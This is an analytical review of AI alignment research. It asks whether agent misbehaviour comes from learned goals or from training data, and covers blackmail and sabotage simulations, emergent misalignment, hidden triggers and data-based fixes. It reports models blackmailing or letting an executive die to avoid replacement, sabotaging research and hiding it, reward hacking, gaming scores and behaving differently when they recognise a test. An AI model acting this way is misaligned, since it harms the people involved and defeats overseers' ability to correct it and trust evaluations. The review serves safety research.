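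Training may still have produced a general readiness to put an assigned goal above other rules. That readiness depended on the goal, since telling Opus 4 to put ethical principles first cut leaks to 2%. It was also hard to stop with instructions. In the version with both a conflict and a threat, when Anthropic added direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaks only from 96% to 75%.

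The runs with only a threat are better evidence of a learned goal, because nobody had assigned one. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, which suggests that its earlier behavior depended on the goal in the prompt. Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, and self-preservation is the obvious candidate for its goal. But in their written reasoning, some models called self-preservation critical, some argued that the shutdown would hurt the company, and some doubted that the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a combination of these and could not say how much an inherent drive for self-preservation contributed.

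### Reasoning about training without a prompt

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future and used this to help decide how to act. The finding avoids the problem of assigned motives because the tests mentioned neither training nor future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

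They call this update-aware reasoning. It worries them because a model with a bad goal would need it to protect that goal from training. But in their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers wanted.

The finding shows that a model can raise the subject of its own future training without any cue from the prompt, so following instructions can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that a lasting goal lies behind the reasoning. People have written a great deal about how training might change an AI's goals, and a model could reproduce that argument like any other. Højmark and Newman instead guess that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model came to think about how its environment worked and what would earn a reward. OpenAI has reported elaborate reasoning of this kind, which it calls metagaming, in one of its models late in reinforcement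 learning. OpenAI found that the reasoning made it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a test.

Transcripts can show that update-aware reasoning occurs, but testing whether it affects GLM-5.3's actions would require comparing them in matched situations with and without the reasoning. Even a clear effect would not show whether the same goal appears across situations.

### How fully does an agent pursue a given goal?

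When researchers assign a goal openly, they can measure how fully an agent pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compute it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

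where $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best score the agent's own abilities allow. A clumsy agent that does its best therefore scores 1, and a skilled agent that doesn't bother scores less.

In one of their tasks, an agent has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a handful of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Each measurement is typically off by about 10%, so the agent should measure every block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers 17, and the agent's real towers 16.5. The agent's goal-directedness is then its 1.5-centimeter gain over random towers divided by the simulated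 gain of 2 centimeters, or 0.75.

Most of the eight models tested were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, so goal-directedness may be a lasting property of a model. But all four tasks used blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

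These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt's team points out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would work against careful measuring. If so, the missing effort would be a sign of another aim that came from training. Their measure can't distinguish such an aim from a lack of effort.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behavior and the internal activity of an agent moving through a grid toward a goal. The agent did about as well when they changed the grid without making it harder. Its network's internal activity contained a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and its actions broadly fitted this map. The goal was therefore more than an observer's convenient description, at least in this simple setting,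 although the task had again supplied it.

### Apes, actors and accidents

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the strongest criticism of research in this area. It compares work on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

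Summerfield's team finds similar weaknesses in the scheming literature, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that assumes a mind. One of their examples is a study of models cheating at chess, which counted some moves as hacks merely because they were unexpected, a standard that a bad move would also meet. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that one model in the study, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, was cheating.

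Their most useful suggestion is to repeat an alarming test with a harmless story. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and it wavers between them. This conflict has the same form as the one in many scheming studies, but nobody would call it dangerous to humanity. Anthropic's study had a control condition that removed the conflict and the threat but kept the menacing story. The dessert test would show whether a model needs a hidden goal to waver between two instructions. It would be less informative about safety, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests should behave differently when one option is blackmail.

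The same paper compares a model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. We can't infer from the performance what the actor wants or how the actor behaves off stage. The comparison draws on a 2023 proposal by Shanahan and colleagues that a model learns many characters from its training text and the prompt brings one of them out. Johnson's emails read like the setup of a thriller, and in a thriller a cornered agent uses the secret it has found. On this view, the model doesn't need a goal of its own to resort to blackmail, so the role-play account is a version of the data explanation.

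However, predicting Alex's next email still requires knowing what Alex wants. Under the role-play account, the goal belongs to the character instead of the model, and it lasts only as long as the prompt keeps that character in place. This distinction affects how widely the behavior will occur, but the outcome for Johnson is much the same.

One of Anthropic's results seems to count against a simple version of the account. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in an evaluation. A model only acting out a story should not have hesitated more when it took the situation to be artificial. But a test is not the same as a story, and a well-trained model might be more careful in a test. Anthropic also warns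 that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

A different group of skeptics thinks that failures are often too erratic to come from any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

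An agent that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0. If its mistakes have no consistent direction, the incoherence is close to 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally successful. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

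In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to Anthropic's study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 assist a fictional founder who was hiding a payment from investors. No single goal, good or bad, predicts what it did across three runs. It helped conceal the payment in one, refused to send a misleading notice in another, and in a third sent the notice but later warned the investors not to rely on it.

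Hägele's results are less relevant to learned goals than they first appear, because the tasks had known right answers and the team believes that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. A consistently wrong goal would be more likely to develop where training rewards the wrong thing, and the team expects bias to dominate in those cases as models improve.

Their measure also gives a very different result for the blackmail runs. If a run with blackmail counts as an error of 1 and a run without it as 0, then a model that blackmails in a fraction $p$ of runs has an average squared error of $p$, made up of a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Incoherence is then $1-p$, or 4% for Claude Opus 4 and 85% for GPT-4o. Opus 4 was thus extremely consistent in this scenario, though Anthropic had tuned the scenario on that model.

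### When the wording changes

A model's preferences are more stable under small changes of wording than under changes of setting. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' choices between pairs of outcomes were consistent enough to fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value. The choices held up under rephrasing and translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) placed such choices inside ordinary writing tasks, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models.

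The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same across these settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. An exchange rate is, for example, the number of lives in one region that a model treats as equal to one life in another. In a separate test of opinions about countries, changing the writing task had a significant effect in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, and in 15 of 60 for a small Llama model, the least sensitive. These effects were far larger than those of paraphrasing.

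A fixed goal shouldn't depend on whether the agent is writing an essay or a Reddit post. The role-play account predicts that a model writing for Reddit will choose what a Reddit user would choose. The model might also have its own values that it doesn't express there, but nobody has shown that it does.

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option gets better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed the comparison between a ladder and a statement if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

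| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A model choosing at random would pass well under 1% of the time, so these models have some order in their preferences. But even the best model failed a quarter of the comparisons, and the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one.

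How strongly a prompt states a goal also affects how an agent behaves. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt significantly influence how often GPT-5 deceives. In Anthropic's study, a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from 0 to 12%. These results are weaker evidence against a fixed goal than Trhlik's, because a more forceful instruction gives even a goal-directed agent a reason to act differently. On this point, the evidence favors imitation over a fixed goal.

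### New means to the same end

The variety of methods the models used favors the goal explanation. In some runs where models didn't blackmail Johnson, they tried to stop the shutdown in other ways. Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about the affair to try to distract him with a family crisis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company to try to get him fired. Anthropic also found that the models preferred ethical methods and turned to harmful ones when no ethical ones were available. The description "It is trying to prevent the replacement" covers all these actions, while a list of typical emails would have to include each one separately.

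Lynch's team saw the same pattern in newer models. They made Gemini 3.1 Pro the lead research agent on a fictional project and gave it a record of its own earlier objections to an experiment. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, using several methods, and hid what it had done in 11 of those runs. Most of the other 11 models sometimes interfered too, but almost always openly. The team had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, and they warn against ranking models on 20 runs each.

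Stories about determined characters contain many different schemes, as a defender of the role-play account can point out. Even on that account, the quickest way to predict the scheme is to ask what the character is trying to achieve. The variety of means therefore counts against the claim that nothing beyond the data needs describing. This variety doesn't show that training created the goal, because Gemini's objections came from the project's history, just as Alex's goal came from the system prompt.

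### Spread to unrelated tasks

The evidence on whether such failures spread is thinner. Anthropic made a more extreme version of its scenario, in which the agent had the same goal but could prevent its replacement by canceling an emergency alert and leaving the executive to die. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, more often than it had blackmailed him. GPT-4.5 did so in 7%, compared with 67% for blackmail, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did, compared with 65%. If the assigned goal alone had governed the models' choices, the rates should have been similar. Something else restrained some of the models, and knowing the goal isn't enough to tell which ones. The two scenarios are also related, since they involve the same executive and the same threat.

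*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) provides a better test, and Summerfield's team singles it out for its careful study of how a harmful behavior generalizes. It reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. Close imitation of the training examples wouldn't explain this, and neither would a specific goal such as serving American interests, which should affect behavior only where those interests are at stake.

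The role-play account fits better. If an untrustworthy character would produce the narrow examples, training on them could bring out that character, who would then be untrustworthy in other tasks too. Ajavi and colleagues cite a growing body of work that finds stable patterns inside models corresponding to such characters, with links between different aspects of behavior. The evidence tentatively favors explaining the behavior by a character learned from text rather than by a specific goal. This explanation still traces the failure to the data, but a developer who inspected only the narrow examples would have had little reason to expect trouble in other tasks.

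## Do data fixes still work on agents?

Changing the training data can stop a language-model agent from misbehaving in a test, but the examples most like the failure don't always help most. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's work to stop its models from blackmailing people in simulations, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. They experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter Anthropic post on the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

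### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic now thinks the behavior came largely from a tendency the pretrained model already had, though it initially also considered whether post-training (everything after a model has learned to predict text) had rewarded the behavior by accident. It thinks post-training did too little to discourage the tendency. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, which had been enough for chatbots but wasn't enough for agents.

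Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. If post-training had rewarded the misbehavior, the rate of misbehavior should have risen. Instead it fell slightly and leveled off early, as one would expect if this training had neither caused the misbehavior nor done much to remove it.

Kutasov's team suspected that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to act. To check, they changed the AI's name in a scenario where it can sabotage cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under "Claude", although the rate was still high for "Claude". Safety training had apparently shaped a character called Claude, which the model partly dropped when given another name.

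Researchers also tried to change a model's expectations about AIs. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it the same ordinary chat training as a comparison model. Misbehavior fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In later reinforcement learning, models that began with better behavior remained better behaved than the others, and even the comparison model improved.

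The team also considered a third possibility, that training for other skills, such as coding, had generalized badly. These tests are weaker evidence against that than against faulty safety rewards, because the reinforcement learning runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and so didn't test the effect of coding tasks. The stories worked, but the success of a fix doesn't establish what caused the problem.

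A more direct test is to vary a model's pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. The added documents, such as news articles and science fiction, made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

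| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The advantage persisted after identical post-training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

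OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker results from trying this on a stronger model. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs, then trained it to reason. On Tice's own questions, the models came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On tests of agents, the two models and a third that had skipped the documents were about equally aligned on average. The exception was the blackmail test, which OpenAI ran as a chat and where the documents about aligned AIs helped more.

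OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how the documents and safety training would combine. The documents were also all fictional scenarios in which an AI picks a good or bad action. Anthropic's documents described one character more fully, which could explain the difference in results, but nobody has compared the two kinds of document in the same model.

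### The examples closest to the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious data fix, training on examples similar to three tests of misbehavior (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. The average rate of misbehavior across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

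They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI declined the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed its values and explained why the option was wrong. Training on the new transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

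The most efficient dataset consisted of chats in which a user has an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. None showed an AI facing temptation. In one chat, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control of the riskier decisions. Three million tokens of these chats did as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test.

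| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI declines, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines and discusses its values, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The last row shows how much rewriting the advice mattered. Before training, Claude reread each piece of advice alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step the advice hardly helped, so ethical questions alone were not enough. Kutasov's team concludes that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it recommends. That is plausible, but rewriting can also make answers clearer, longer or more careful.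 Isolating the effect of the reasons would require comparing answers that were equally good in other respects.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that live up to it. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different starting model and a single test, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Some stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and explained its reasons. The team doesn't know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

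Small changes to the form of the data also helped. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats made the models improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were useless in those chats.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that training close to the test can generalize poorly. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. In the experiments, too, training on the advice dataset improved scores on a broader set of simulated conversations more than training on the test-like scenarios did.

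Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they warn that other companies' models might respond differently. They say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also acknowledge that Opus 4.5's perfect score doesn't rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

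### The same code with a different request

Data can also spoil an agent's behavior in ways the data's contents don't suggest. In the 2025 experiments that named emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. When the team trained models on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the models showed almost none of the broader misbehavior.

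The code therefore can't be the whole problem. A defender of the data explanation can reply that each example pairs a request with an answer, and that insecure code is the wrong answer to an ordinary request but the right one for a teacher who asks for it. On this view, Betley's first dataset was mislabeled, like a photo of a cow labeled "horse".

That reply fits a second set of experiments less well. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) kept both the requests and the insecure code, but added one sentence before each example: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that sentence, the models still wrote insecure code but misbehaved far less on other subjects. A neutral sentence about writing code did not have this effect.

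Tan's team suggests that training changes a model less when an example is less surprising. Telling a model that it is evil already makes it more likely to write bad code, so training on bad code would change its general character less. Their simplest experiment shows the same effect with harmless data. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

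They also found emergent misalignment from data with no wrong answers. In that data, the assistant only expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on these answers sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the sentence about being evil also reduced this misalignment. A check for errors or dangerous content would have passed the whole dataset.

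MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a related result in 2025 from Anthropic's own training environments. Models that learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, also became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompt said that such hacks were acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The result also makes Kutasov's third possibility, that skills training generalized badly, more credible in general, even if it was not the main cause of the blackmail.

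People usually call a dataset defective because of something they can find by inspecting it, such as a mislabeled picture or a missing group. Here the same answers are harmful or fairly harmless depending on what the model learns from them about the kind of assistant it is. One can still call the harmful version defective, but only after finding out what a particular model learns from it.

That inference depends partly on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before training on the narrow data to predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity, already present before fine-tuning, that carries the broad misbehavior. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning, without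 removing the bad data, reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on the data produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

These are strong results against the sufficiency claim, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad generalization contested. It also warns that measured rates can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

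Reframing may also hide some of the harm rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the insecure code written for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers added a mention of preparing a class to the same questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, barely showed the effect (0.3%).

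### Choosing situations by regret

The fixes so far depend on someone guessing which examples will teach the right lesson. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to choose training situations automatically. They used simple games like those in which agents had learned the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns 0.99 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce this mouse, even though it ignores the cheese.

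The method replaces the average score with regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the agent gets. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta).$$

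The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret in most mazes and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep giving the mouse those rare mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution to this problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of the available mazes, as long as the agent can see the whole maze.

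With standard training, mice learned to go to the cheese instead of the corner only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough. The results were worse in a game with keys and chests, where the program had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. Good scores were so rare in the important levels that the estimates were misleading, and one regret-based method did worse than standard training. When the researchers supplied the exact best scores, that method worked in all three games, even when the goal and its proxy differed in only one level in 100,000.

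This is a data fix in that it changes only which mazes the agent trains on. One advantage is that nobody needs to know the proxy in advance. But the program has to use the agent's behavior to choose the mazes, and it needs a reliable reward for the true goal in the situations where the proxy fails. In a maze, a computer can provide that reward by checking whether the mouse reached the cheese. The method would not help with the classifier that judges code by an engineer's labels, since the engineer misses the faults that would distinguish the proxy from the true goal.

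### Automated repair

When developers can measure a failure, AI systems can now search for a fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

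The agents were scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result their method closed, using a geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, so agents had to improve on all of them. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

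The breadth of the tests mattered, because improvements did not generalize when the agents optimized a single benchmark. Anthropic found something similar when it trained on data close to the blackmail test. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 human researchers, but the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

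The evidence for the data explanation is mixed. Most methods trained a model on its own selected or relabeled outputs, without a stronger model to imitate. Larger training sets did not raise scores, and when Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data in one run, the objective mattered more. But in a separate experiment, they let Claude Sonnet 5 change only the data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

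The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning. Their check for lost abilities was also fairly loose. The ten best methods all lowered instruction-following scores, by up to 12 points, but the samples were too small for the drops to be statistically significant. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts.

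### Is the data still the lever?

Most of these results support those who trace failures to the data. Anthropic reduced blackmail by adding transcripts, documents and stories to the training data, and Sonnet 5 nearly matched a full production process with a small dataset. Even the sentence that Tan's team added is a change to the training examples. The claim that data causes these failures holds up well, and so does the claim that changing the data can fix them, at least for failures that developers can measure.

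But the usual way of choosing the data worked badly. For classifiers, Ng recommends finding training examples that better match the cases the system gets wrong. For the blackmail, that meant scenarios in which an AI declines a similar temptation, but training on 30 million tokens of them removed less than a third of the misbehavior. The advice dataset matched the test much less closely and worked far better. To teach the model what to value, its designers started with the behavior that worried them, listed the principles in the constitution relevant to it, and wrote situations to test each one.

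This doesn't prove that Claude now has those values. A model could learn to play a principled character, or just to write careful ethical prose before it acts. Kutasov's team found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that the training had not fully worked. Still, a description of the intended character helped the developers find good data. They would not have found it by counting the kinds of scenario in the training set.

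### Why a passed test means less for an agent

The developer of the cow classifier can test a fix on a random sample of pictures from the places where the classifier will be used, but an agent's developer rarely has an equivalent sample. Serious opportunities to do harm are uncommon in an agent's ordinary work, so testers have to invent them, and the invented situations are not a random sample of those the agent will encounter.

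Even within one scenario, an agent that misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier, but one act of sabotage can do more harm than many misclassified images.

Agents can also behave well in a test and badly in a setting that looks only slightly different. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. They also trained it on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the model seemed almost entirely aligned on standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when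 the prompt asked it to format them as code.

Classifiers have hidden triggers too, such as the watermark on cartons in ImageNet. But the misbehavior a trigger sets off in an agent can be much broader than the training examples, as it was with the insecure code. A tester who didn't know about the bad examples would be unlikely to think of a prompt that sets it off. More safety training may not remove the problem. According to Dubiński's team, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

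Unlike an image classifier, an agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was in an evaluation. A data fix could therefore lower the measured rate of misbehavior by making the agent more likely to recognize tests. OpenAI raises this possibility about training on documents that discuss AI safety.

Repeatedly fixing the failures a test finds makes the test less informative. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, a low score showed mainly that the training had worked on such scenarios.
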